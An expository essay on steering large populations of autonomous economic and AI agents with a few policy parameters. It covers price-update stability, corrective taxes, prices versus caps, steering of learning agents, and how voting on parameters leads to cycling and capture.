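# Steering many autonomous economic agents with a few policy parameters

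## What it means to steer many agents with a few numbers

Governments and central banks usually influence what people buy and how much they work by setting tax rates, interest rates, tolls and fines, and letting people decide how to respond. Anyone who runs a system in which computer programs do the buying and selling can use the same method. Suppose a thousand AI agents, belonging to a few hundred owners, share one pool of computing capacity. The agents pay a price per unit, which the owners can change by vote, and nobody assigns jobs to machines. If the owners raise the price, some agents will put off work that can wait, some will find a cheaper way to do the same job, and the rest will pay the higher price. The owners don't need to know beforehand how each agent will respond.

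Each program in this example is an *autonomous economic agent*, meaning a program, firm or person that chooses how to buy, sell, work or use resources in pursuit of a goal, without instructions for each action. If a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) makes the decisions, the program is a *language-model agent*. The price per unit is a *policy parameter*, a number that applies to the whole population and that a collective, an official or a rule can change. Tax rates, fees, caps and penalties are also policy parameters. *Steering* means changing such parameters to move a population's behaviour towards a chosen goal, without commanding individual agents.

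A *price signal* is a price that shows each agent how scarce something is. An agent that sees the pool's price go from 2 credits to 3 can cut back without knowing anything about the other 999 agents. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to others that the agent causing it is neither charged nor paid for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, which makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. The paper suggests charging a fee to add data, with higher fees for data more similar to what the database already holds. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done a *corrective tax*, or Pigouvian tax. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium can be bad, as when capacity is free and every agent floods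 the pool with requests because none would gain by being the only one to hold back.

### The steering loop

Steering a population with a policy parameter takes repeated adjustment. The policymaker measures the state of the system, chooses a value for the parameter, announces it, lets the agents adapt, and measures again. *TaxAgent* (2025) simulates this loop with a language model as the government. The model uses household data and economy-wide figures to set tax rates, the simulated households respond, and the model receives the new figures for the next round.

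The first measurement usually leaves out something important. The pool's owners can see how busy it is, but not how urgent each job is. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with the same kind of gap. A planner sets taxes for four simulated agents that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. It tries to balance total output against equality of income, but it cannot see how skilled each agent is at building. A low income could therefore mean low skill or little effort, which call for different taxes.

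Choosing a value also requires predicting how agents will respond, so better data would not settle the choice. The Saez formula, a standard method in tax theory, derives the best tax rate from how strongly incomes react to taxation, and it treats that strength as fixed. *LLM Economist* (2025) argues that the reaction shifts when rates change, so the best rate shifts too.

Even announcing the number takes care, because a price that changes every second is of little use to an agent already committed to a ten-hour job. Whoever sets the price must also decide how much to disclose. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of the monitoring systems from the agents so that the agents cannot game them. But then owners cannot check whether a price rise was justified, and this problem seems to me harder to escape than it first looks.

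The agents then adapt to the parameter itself, whatever its purpose was. If large jobs carry a surcharge, an agent can split one large job into fifty small ones. If many agents run on similar software, they may all move to the same cheap hour and overload it.

The second measurement has to separate the effect of the new number from the effects of everything else that changed. In the house-building experiment, the planner resets taxes every 100 steps of a 1,000-step run while the agents are still learning, so output may rise after a tax cut simply because the agents have had more practice.

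Even when every step works, a loop can also fail by reacting too strongly. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) describes an operator that tries to prevent overload with two numbers, a price multiplier and a congestion threshold above which a surcharge applies. The paper compares cases in which the operator, the consumers, both or neither adapt. Behaviour is most complex when both adapt, and it includes swings between under-reaction and over-reaction.

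Simple arithmetic is enough to produce such swings. Let each of the thousand agents want 16 − 2*p* units an hour at a price of *p* credits, and let the pool supply 10,000 units. Demand then matches supply at 3 credits. Now let a fixed formula raise the price by *k* credits for every 1,000 units of excess demand, and lower it in the same way when demand falls short. Each round multiplies the distance between the price and 3 by (1 − 2*k*). The number *k* is the *step size*, the strength with which the formula reacts to each new measurement. Starting from 2 credits, the price moves as follows:

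| Step size *k* | Price over the first four rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2, 2.5, 2.75, 2.88 | approaches 3 |
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | reaches 3 at once |
| 1 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | swings for ever |
| 1.2 | 2, 4.4, 1.04, 5.74 | swings ever more widely |

The safe step size depends on how strongly the agents react to price. If they learned to react twice as strongly, the formula with *k* = 0.5, which had worked perfectly, would oscillate forever. A rule tuned to last year's population can therefore fail this year even though nobody has changed it.

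### Four ways to set the number

The pool's owners vote on the price. This gives the people who pay it a say, but voting is slow, and an owner who uses the pool heavily has a reason to vote for a low price whatever state the pool is in. Agents can also be the voters. In *AgentCity* (2026), they propose, debate and vote on the rules of their economy, then write those rules into programs that enforce them.

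The formula in the table is an *update rule*, a fixed formula that changes a parameter automatically in response to a measurement. It can act within seconds and treats all agents alike. But someone still has to make the political choice of target and step size, and the formula keeps reacting to its one measurement even after that measurement has stopped tracking the goal.

An official or planner can consider more than a formula can, and can adjust when circumstances change. Finance ministries work this way, and so does the language model in *TaxAgent*. The drawback is that a great deal depends on one party's judgement and motives.

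A market forecast is the least familiar method. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to a later measurement, such as the share of urgent jobs that finish on time. One contract applies if the group sets the price at 3 credits and another if it sets the price at 4. The group adopts whichever price has the better forecast and cancels the trades on the other. The group still has to decide what to measure, and a market with little trading is easy to manipulate.

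Real systems mix these methods. Members may vote on the step size of a formula, or elect the official who sets a rate.

Whatever the method for setting a parameter, three terms describe people's relationship to it. *Legitimacy* is whether the people subject to the parameter have good reason to accept how it is set. Owners who saw the usage figures and had a vote on a price rise have more reason to accept it than owners who discover it on a bill. *Capture* is a small interested group gaining lasting control over how a parameter is set, as when the five heaviest users fill the pricing committee and keep the price low for years. *Manipulation* is distorting a vote, a measurement or a market to move a parameter in one's favour, for example by registering 300 fake accounts to gain 300 votes on the pool's price.

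### Why the question has become practical

AI agents have begun to spend real money, but not yet much. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count from a company that screens online orders for fraud, put agent orders in the Black Friday week of 2026 at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, though that earlier level was tiny. The payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million of agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe handled in total over the same period in 2025. Lack of trust is one obstacle. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

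The subject is pressing mainly because of who owns the agents; shopping volumes alone would not make it so. A company that runs a team of agents can instruct them directly and has little need of taxes or fees. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, describes most present-day cases as teams of this kind, but it also describes the first systems in which agents with many different owners meet on shared infrastructure. Nobody has the authority to instruct all the agents in such a system. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon transact with one another, and says that researchers lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor how such groups change. Predicting, measuring and monitoring these changes is the first step of the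 steering loop.

*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, predicts that agents' payments will be smaller, faster and more numerous than people's. A committee that meets monthly cannot follow such payments one by one, but it can set the terms on which they are made.

### The argument of "Virtual Agent Economies"

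*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025), an earlier paper by much the same Google DeepMind group, makes the case for designing those terms early. It considers "sandbox economies", sets of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and classifies them by their origin and their boundary with the human economy. People build an *intentional* economy for a purpose, while an *emergent* one grows as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Trouble on either side can spread across a *permeable* boundary, while an *impermeable* one blocks it.

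The simulated economies in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), where a policymaker can test a tax reform before imposing it, are intentional and close to impermeable. Shopping agents that pay ordinary shops with ordinary money are the opposite, emergent and permeable. An emergent economy that is fully permeable is, in practice, just AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for that corner unless something changes, because no single actor controls permeability, the design variable they consider critical. It results from the choices of everyone who deploys agents or trades with them. A firm that kept its agents out of ordinary markets would lose business and leave the overall boundary about as open as before. Closing the boundary would take collective action, which is hard to organise.

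The argument is plausible, and later events have mostly fitted it. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that participants at a mid-2026 meeting observed companies building the infrastructure for machine payments largely outside existing payments regulation. But "unplanned" needs a qualification, because companies are planning parts of the system without a plan for the whole. By Forter's count, a fifth of agent orders in late November 2026 went through a commerce protocol, a shared technical standard that somebody designed.

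Tomašev and colleagues see several dangers in a permeable boundary. Perhaps the most significant, in their view, is that agents displace human workers while people who can afford better agents widen their advantage. They also warn that an event like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that many researchers attribute to automated trading, could happen among AI agents and spread to the human economy. But an agent economy that was completely sealed off would be useless, because it could not affect anything outside. Each channel that makes the agents valuable can also let harm escape, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem in their December follow-up.

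Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose markets that people can steer. No central office could gather the preferences of millions of users and act on them, but markets do something similar through prices. People can also change incentives quickly after agents are in use. One design gives every user an equal budget of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for computing power, data and priority. Its fairness test, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that after the auction no user should prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding. They also propose "mission economies", which reward agents for contributing to a shared goal. They want to start with small trials, for example on a university's electricity grid or in a farming district's water supply.

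*Summary of a new DeepMind paper* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called this "perhaps the most important (and interesting) mechanism design problem facing us". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a desired result. *Virtual Agent Economies* offers analogies and proposals but reports no trial of its own. It suggests, explicitly as a conjecture, that AI agents may be easier to coordinate than people. It also assumes that a society has already chosen the goal of a mission economy through consensus and proper democratic processes, though choosing that goal may be the hardest part in practice.

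To judge an actual attempt at steering, we therefore need to know whether the population responds as intended when the number changes, and who controls the number. A price can keep the computing pool running smoothly even if its five largest users picked it for themselves.

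## How prices coordinate separate decisions, and when a few are enough

The owners of the computing pool set one price without knowing what any agent's jobs are worth. Economists have long argued about how much that ignorance matters. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against the idea that a central office could plan an economy if it had enough data. In Hayek's view, much useful knowledge consists of short-lived local facts, such as a ship about to sail half empty or a machine that stands idle this week. Statistics cannot give a planner these facts, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that the person on the spot should decide, but that person knows little about the rest of the economy and needs some way to fit the decision to everyone else's.

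Prices let people respond to changes without knowing what caused them. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, so users of tin economise and makers of substitutes produce more, though most of them never learn why. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches a few dials. He claimed only that people move in the right direction, and that their adjustments are probably never perfect. Optimisation theory shows when they would be perfect.

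### The price as a multiplier

Let agent *i* get a benefit *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), measured in credits, from using *x*ᵢ units of a shared resource with capacity *C*. The best allocation makes the sum of the benefits as large as possible while total use stays within *C*. To find it directly, somebody would have to know every agent's benefits. A method that goes back to the mathematician Lagrange replaces the limit with a charge *p* on each unit, and maximises

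Σ*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p*(Σ*x*ᵢ − *C*).

The number *p* is the *multiplier* on the capacity limit. Apart from the constant *pC*, the expression is a sum of terms, one per agent, of the form *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *px*ᵢ. A selfish agent paying *p* per unit would maximise its term anyway, because the term is its benefit minus its bill.

It takes only a few lines to prove that the selfish choices are also the best ones for the group. Take a price at which the agents' choices *x*ᵢ add up to exactly *C*, and compare them with any other allocation *y*ᵢ that fits within capacity. Each agent preferred *x*ᵢ at that price, so *U*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) − *py*ᵢ is no larger than *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *px*ᵢ. Adding this up over all agents, the other allocation can beat the selfish one by at most *p*(Σ*y*ᵢ − *C*), which is zero or negative. (The total counts benefits in credits, so an agent whose owner can afford to pay more also weighs more in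 it.)

Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, applied the result to data networks. Each link has its own price, which it adjusts using only the total traffic passing through it. A computer that sends data faces only the sum of the prices along its path. The network needs one price per link, however many computers are sending. The number of prices depends on how many limits the agents share, not on how many agents there are, which is the basic reason a few numbers can guide a large population.

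### Three agents and nine units

Suppose agents A, B and C demand 8 − *p*, 6 − *p* and 4 − *p* units, never below zero, and capacity is 9. Total demand is 18 − 3*p*, so the market clears at a price of 3, and the agents take 5, 3 and 1 units. Each agent values its last bit of capacity at 3 credits per unit, so no transfer between them would raise their total benefit. That total is 44.5 credits, compared with 40.5 if each agent received 3 units.

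The price also guides investment. Adding a tenth unit of capacity would lower the clearing price to 2.67 and raise total benefit by 2.83 credits. If another machine costs less than the 2.83 credits, the owners should buy it.

The result depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit is worth less to an agent than the one before. Suppose instead that two agents each need exactly 6 units at once for a job worth 30 credits. Below 5 credits per unit both want to run, which takes 12 units, and above 5 neither does. At exactly 5 each is indifferent, so the price cannot settle which of them gets the machines. The pool's owners would also need a queue, a lottery or an auction. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) warn of the same difficulty in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, which covers the use of such prices to split up large calculations. Even with the right prices, finding the right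 quantities can take extra work.

The argument also assumes that no agent is large enough to move the price, but in this small example agent A is. If A takes only 3.75 units, the price has to fall to 2.375 before the others will use the rest. A's benefit minus its bill rises from 12.5 to about 14.1 credits, while total benefit falls from 44.5 to 43.3. Among a thousand agents of similar size, an agent would gain almost nothing by reducing its demand this way, so in this respect prices work better in large populations. But this advantage depends on the number of independent decision-makers. If one owner runs 300 of the thousand agents and coordinates their demands, those 300 behave like one very large agent.

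A third condition is that agents pay for all the harm they cause. The section on corrective taxes below takes that up.

### Finding the price, and overshooting it

An update rule can find the clearing price without anyone calculating it in advance. Here, the rule changes the price after each round by *k* times excess demand. Economists call this *tâtonnement*, French for groping.

| Round | Price with *k* = 0.5 | Demand | Price with *k* = 0.7 | Demand |
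|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 1.19 | 14.43 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 8.25 | 4.99 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 2.875 | 9.375 | 1.50 | 13.49 |
| Long run | 3 | 9 | 1.75 and 4.375 in turn | 12.75 and 5.25 in turn |

With the larger step, the price never settles, and demand ends up alternating between 12.75 and 5.25 units from round to round. The average is 9, so a weekly report of average demand would show no problem even though the pool was overloaded half the time and partly idle the other half.

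Near the clearing price of 3, raising the price by one credit reduces demand by 3 units, one from each agent, so each round multiplies the price's distance from 3 by (1 − 3*k*). The distance shrinks only if *k* is below 2/3. At *k* = 0.7 the factor is −1.1, so each round moves the price to the other side of 3 and 10% farther away. The swings stop growing because agent C drops out when the price passes 4, and the remaining two agents together respond less to price changes than all three did.

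The 3 in this formula is the number of agents. With 30 agents of the same kind and ten times the capacity, the limit on *k* falls to 0.067, and with 3,000 it falls to 0.00067. Low and Lapsley's limit for a whole network has the same form: 2 divided by the product of how strongly a user can react to price, the number of links on the longest path, and the number of users on the most crowded link. Prices set by a formula that worked in a pilot can therefore start to oscillate because more agents joined.

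One remedy is to base price changes on excess demand as a percentage of capacity. The safe limit then stays the same if the number of agents and capacity grow together. Ethereum, a blockchain that sets its transaction fee by formula, uses this kind of rule. This kind of rule does not help if the agents become more sensitive to price, or if many of them react the same way at the same threshold.

If the step is very small, the price takes a long time to reach the right level. When demand jumps rather than changing gradually, even a small constant step may leave an error. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) studies buyers with fixed budgets who can switch all their spending from one good to another when relative prices change. The paper's upper bound on the distance from equilibrium shrinks each round, but only to a remainder that is larger for larger steps.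 For such cases, Boyd and colleagues suggest a step that shrinks over time, for instance *k*, then *k*/2, then *k*/3. This suits a calculation with a fixed answer, but in a market where demand keeps changing, the steps would eventually become too small to keep up.

### Prices that never settle

Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, found economies in which prices never reach equilibrium unless they start there, however small each price adjustment is. Even when prices adjust continuously, they circle the equilibrium forever.

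In the best-known example of prices that never settle, three people each own one unit of a different good. The owner of good 1 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the owner of good 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants goods 3 and 1. Equal prices clear all three markets. If the price of good 1 doubles, its owner becomes richer and buys 2/3 of a unit of it instead of 1/2, while the owner of good 3 can afford only 1/3. Demand for good 1 is still exactly one unit, so nothing pushes its price back down. Demand for good 2 rises to 7/6 and demand for good 3 falls to 5/6, so the price of good 2 rises and the price of good 3 falls. These changes shift demand again, and the three prices keep cycling without returning to equality.

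*Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory market with the same structure as Scarf's model, in which participants traded through bids and offers and no formula set the price. Average prices orbited in the direction the model predicts, and they converged in the versions where it predicts convergence.

The computing pool avoids the problem because it has a single price and the agents' budgets do not depend on it. An economy where agents earn their budgets by selling services to one another is closer to Scarf's, because each price change also changes who can afford to buy.

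### Charging for harm

Suppose each unit of computing causes 4 credits of harm to outsiders, for example because a dirty generator powers the machines. At a price of 3, the agents use 9 units, gain 44.5 credits and cause 36 credits of harm, for a net gain of 8.5. At a price of 4, they use 6 units (4, 2 and 0), gain 34 credits and cause 24 credits of harm, for a net gain of 10. The three units they gave up were worth between 3 and 4 credits each, less than the 4 credits of harm each caused. If the harm were only 1 credit per unit, the owners would have no reason to raise the price, since the agents already pay 3 and full use of the pool is still worthwhile.

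Users can also harm each other, as drivers do by slowing one another down. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the toll on a road equals the traffic on it under the best overall traffic pattern, multiplied by the delay that one more unit of traffic adds for each driver.

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, give an example in which commuters choose between two routes. Route B always takes half an hour, while route A takes *x* hours on average if a share *x* of the commuters use it. Without a toll, commuters choose A until it is no faster than B, so half of them take it and the average trip lasts 30 minutes. The average trip is shortest, at 26.25 minutes, when only a quarter of them take A. By the formula, the toll on A that produces this split is worth 15 minutes of a commuter's time.

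With the toll in place, a commuter's travel time and toll together are equivalent to half an hour on each route, the same as before. The whole gain, equivalent to 3.75 minutes per person, is in the toll revenue. If the authority spends that revenue on something the commuters don't value, the policy is efficient but they are no better off. Commuters have much more reason to regard the toll as legitimate if they get the money back.

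### One instrument for each goal

Setting one price can be enough to meet one goal, but the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government with several independent goals needs at least as many independent instruments, for the same reason that solving two equations generally takes two unknowns.

Suppose the pool's owners want total use of 9 units and also want agent C, which runs a hospital's scheduling, to get 2 of them. The first goal requires a price of 3. The second requires a price of 2, at which total demand would be 12. A discount for C meets both goals. With a price of 3.5 for everyone and 1.5 credits off for C, the agents take 4.5, 2.5 and 2 units. This lowers total benefit by 0.75 credits compared with a single price of 3.

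The second instrument has to act differently from the first. A 10% surcharge on every bill would have the same effect as raising the price by 10%. The discount also relies on recognising agent C, since A would benefit from posing as a hospital.

Under Tinbergen's rule, policymakers generally need at least as many independent parameters as they have goals, which gives a first estimate of how many are enough. The number of goals therefore matters much more than the number of agents, and goals about who gets what also matter a great deal. The same rule applies to tax planners who want both high output and equal incomes.

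### A price or a cap

The owners could also announce a cap of 9 units and let the agents trade permits. If the owners knew demand exactly, a cap of 9 and a price of 3 would give the same result. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice between a cap and a price matters when the owners must decide before they know demand.

Suppose each unit is equally likely to turn out to be worth 1 credit more or 1 credit less than the owners expected. Assume first that machines are plentiful and cost the owners 3 credits per unit to run. At a price of 3, the agents use 12 units in the good case and 6 in the bad one. Both amounts are right because the agents run exactly the jobs that are worth their cost. A cap of 9 units would allow 3 too few in the good case and, if permits are free, 3 too many in the bad one, losing 1.5 credits in either case.

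Now assume that the cooling system fails above 9 units. The price of 3 would shut down the pool in the good case, which occurs half the time, so the cap would be far safer.

Under Weitzman's general condition, a price does better than a cap when the harm from one more unit rises more slowly with total use than the agents' benefit from one more unit falls. A cap does better when that harm rises faster than the benefit falls. An update rule that aims at 9 units is closer to a cap than to a fixed price, since it adjusts the price to hold the quantity. However, it holds the quantity only on average, so temporary peaks in use can still overload a cooling system.

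### Behaviour that changes with the policy

All of these calculations assume that the owners can estimate the agents' demand. *LLM Economist* questioned this assumption for income taxes, but the objection is much older. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy will shift under another, because people make their plans with the policy in mind. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

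Suppose the pool halves its price for one week and use rises by 40%. Much of the rise may come from agents bringing forward next week's jobs while computing is cheap. If the half price were permanent, agents would have no reason to do this, so the lasting increase would be smaller. More data from the same kind of trial would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Unlike a finance ministry, owners of software agents can run copies of the agents under the new rule before adopting it, though the copies also need to expect the rule to last.

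Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. This is *Goodhart's law*, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose the pool's formula sets the price from the length of the job queue at the start of every hour. An agent that learns this will submit its jobs two minutes after the hour. The recorded queue gets shorter and the price falls, but the machines stay just as crowded. The Lucas critique would apply even if the owners measured demand perfectly, whereas Goodhart's law is about agents changing the measurement itself. The usual remedy is to measure something that is hard to fake, such as the computing time agents use.

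### Steering agents that learn

So far, each agent has immediately made its best choice, but software agents often learn by trial and error. Researchers have studied whether payments can steer such agents while they learn, treating the problem as a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, in which one party sets the terms first and the others respond.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first version 2023) assumes very little about the learners. A player's *regret* is the total it would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight, minus the total it did earn, with payments included in both. A *no-regret learner* has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so regret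 per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

A mediator watches the players and wants to move them from a poor equilibrium to a better one. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget, however large, can guarantee success. Suppose two players are stuck on option A when both would do better on B. To make it worthwhile for either player to leave A in a given round, the mediator has to offer more than half a point, and the players can respond with a combination of moves that collects it. A budget of 100 points allows at most 200 such rounds, after which the players return to A for good. Their regret from those rounds is a fixed amount that becomes negligible over a long enough run, so they still count as no-regret learners.

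If the total payment may grow, the mediator can succeed while the *average* payment falls towards zero. The scheme for simple games pays each player a small bonus for making the target move, plus a large compensation if it makes that move and somebody else does not. The target move is then the better choice whatever the others do. Learners with vanishing regret therefore come to depart from it only rarely, and the mediator seldom owes compensation. That leaves the bonus, which can be smaller in longer runs. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, then running sixteen times as many rounds halves the guaranteed limits on both the average payment and the distance from the target.

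The payments can fade only because the target is already an equilibrium, so players who reach it have no reason to leave. A congestion toll brings in money, but it has to stay in place because the best traffic pattern is not an equilibrium without it, and drivers would drift back if the authority removed it. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) also describes a game in which fading payments fail. Even when the mediator gives players information as well, it cannot steer them with vanishing average payments and has to keep paying a constant average amount.

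Zhang and colleagues' method also requires more than a few numbers. Each player's payment depends on every player's move, and the mediator has to know the game and observe the moves. In games with several turns, the mediator may see only the moves actually played, and in that case no fixed cap on a single payment is high enough for every game. As *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes, someone must also have the authority to change the players' payoffs, which an ordinary competitor lacks.

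*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a planner that never learns the agents' private costs. The planner adjusts each agent's charge according to how that agent's action affects the cost to society. The paper proves that behaviour converges to the optimum under any learning rule that would converge if the charges were fixed. The main condition is that the planner must adjust the charges ever more slowly relative to the agents' learning, so that it responds to settled behaviour rather than temporary experiments. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), by the same researchers, the planner alternates between test incentives, which reveal preferences, and incentives based on its current estimates. The first method still needs a separate charge for each agent.

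Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, come closer to a common policy. They study a very large population of interchangeable agents who all face the same schedule of rewards. The mediator doesn't initially know how the agents' world works or what they already earn. It sees how the population is spread across situations and actions, and follows one randomly chosen agent each round. Widmer and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best outcome tends to zero, as does the average spending beyond what is needed to hold the population at its target. But the schedule has an entry for every combination of time step, situation and action, so a modest problem with 10 steps, 20 situations and 5 actions needs 1,000 entries, and these may vary with what the population does.

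Most results for truly common prices come from road traffic. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulates a network with a shortcut that attracts half the drivers and slows everyone down. A single toll that rises with traffic on the shortcut empties it, and the average cost of a trip falls from 8.5 to 8. The authority setting the toll does not need to know exactly how drivers trade money against time.

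Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, considers drivers who differ in how much they value their time. The authority knows how many drivers of each kind there are, but on the road it can only count cars. It therefore sets each toll as if every route already carried its optimal mix of drivers. The tolls are wrong at first and become right as traffic approaches the optimum. For two groups and a simple network, Fujishima gives conditions under which traffic reaches the optimum in the long run from any starting point. An authority that could identify every driver and charged for the exact current harm might do worse, because traffic can then settle into a suboptimal pattern.

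Fudenberg and He leave the tolls fixed. Their commuters know only their own past trips, yet total travel time still approaches the minimum as the commuters become more patient. In that limit, the loss from mistaken tolls is at most twice the largest error in the toll on any route. These results depend on patience. In the two-route example, newcomers expect route A to take 45 minutes on average, so they would try it only for the sake of future trips. If they give the next trip less than a third of the weight of the current one, nobody ever tries A or discovers that it is empty. With the correct toll, the same thing happens at any weight below a half, because the toll makes trying A more expensive.

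## What theory predicts when a group votes on a number

An authority that knows its goal and the agents' demand can use economic theory to calculate what price or toll to charge. When a group votes on the number instead, the result depends on what the voters want and how they vote, and it may be far from the calculated one.

### One number and the middle voter

Suppose five owners of the computing pool must agree on a fee, and their ideal fees are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 credits. As a fee moves away from an owner's ideal in either direction, the owner likes it less. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median ideal, here 4, then beats every other fee in a majority vote. The owners at 1, 2 and 4 vote for it over any higher fee, and the owners at 4, 7 and 10 vote for it over any lower fee.

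The group can also skip the series of votes, ask each owner for a number and adopt the median. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody can then gain by exaggerating. If the owner who wants 10 says 20, the median is still 4. Only a number below 4 from that owner would move it, which would lower the fee.

An average does not give this protection. The average is 4.8 if everyone is honest and 6.8 if the last owner says 20, so the other owners have a reason to exaggerate too. If the group allows any number from 0 to 20, the exaggeration stops when the first three owners say 0, the fourth says 15 and the last says 20. The average is then 7, and no owner can do better by changing only their own number.

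Moulin's result also covers medians that include fixed extra ballots, so a cautious group could add some and owners would still gain nothing by exaggerating. With two permanent ballots at 0, the median of the seven ballots is 2, the highest fee that at most one owner considers too high.

But the median isn't necessarily the best fee. It stays at 4 however much congestion costs the last owner, and it doesn't account for harm to outsiders, who can't vote. Someone can also gain control by collecting votes. In a *token vote*, each unit of a tradable digital token counts as one vote. If the last owner has five tokens and the others have one each, the median of the nine votes is 10, and that owner alone sets the fee.

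Preferences over a single number may also have more than one peak. An owner might most want a fee of 10, which would clear the queue, but prefer 1 to 4, because at 4 they would pay more and still wait. Suppose a second owner ranks the fees 1, 4, 10 and a third ranks them 4, 10, 1. Then 1 beats 4, 4 beats 10, and 10 beats 1, so every fee loses to another.

### Two numbers and the power of the agenda

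With two parameters, majority votes can cycle among plans even if every voter wants only to be as close as possible to a single ideal. Suppose three owners vote on a computing price and a storage fee. Owner A wants both to be 1, B wants 7 for computing and 1 for storage, and C wants 1 for computing and 7 for storage. The table gives the straight-line distance from each plan to each owner's ideal, so smaller numbers are better.

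| Plan (computing, storage) | Owner A | Owner B | Owner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (1, 3) | 2.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Q (5, 1) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| R (3, 5) | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

A and C prefer P to Q, A and B prefer Q to R, and B and C prefer R to P. Whoever orders the votes can therefore choose the winner. A chair who wants Q puts P against R first. R wins, then loses to Q. Other orders would make P or R the winner.

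In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that this power has almost no limit. With such preferences, there is usually no plan that beats all others once the group votes on two or more parameters. A chair can then lead the majority from any plan to any other by choosing the series of votes. For example, the chair can start from R and propose Q, which wins. The chair next proposes making both services free, which A and C prefer to Q, and then charging 7 for both, which B and C prefer to free services. The group ends with a plan that all three owners like less than R, although a majority approved every step.

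The owners in this example never look ahead. If they did, some would vote against the early moves. Robin Hanson (2007) notes in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* that cycling does not seem to be a large problem in real democracies, but suggests that voters' ignorance may be part of the reason. If so, software agents that can score every proposal exactly may be more prone to cycling than people are.

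The usual way to end the cycle is to vote on one parameter at a time. The median computing price and the median storage fee are both 1, so the group settles on 1 for each. However, B and C both prefer 4 for each service, so this result lasts only if the rules forbid them to propose the two changes together.

Forbidding proposals that combine several parameters can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three owners each want 6 credits per job spent on a different service and nothing on the other two. If they vote on one service at a time, the median for each service is 0. All three would be closer to their ideals if the group spent 2 on each service, but the rules don't let anyone propose that. Separate votes also work badly when the right value of one parameter depends on another. An owner who would accept a low price with a strict cap may want a high price without one, so the order of the votes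 matters again.

### Who turns up to vote

If the owners at 1 and 2 in the first example stop voting, the median of the remaining three is 7. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some people are more likely to take part than others. Suppose a change to the fee would save five heavy users 10,000 credits each and cost 300 small users 200 credits each. The small users would lose 60,000 credits in total, more than the 50,000 the heavy users would gain. But if studying the proposal and voting takes 300 credits' worth of time, no small user has a financial reason to do it. A campaign against the change would also benefit small users who didn't help with it, so each can leave the work to somebody else. Each heavy user has far more at stake, and five people can easily agree on a plan.

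George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their benefit, for example to keep out competitors. This kind of capture doesn't require bribery.

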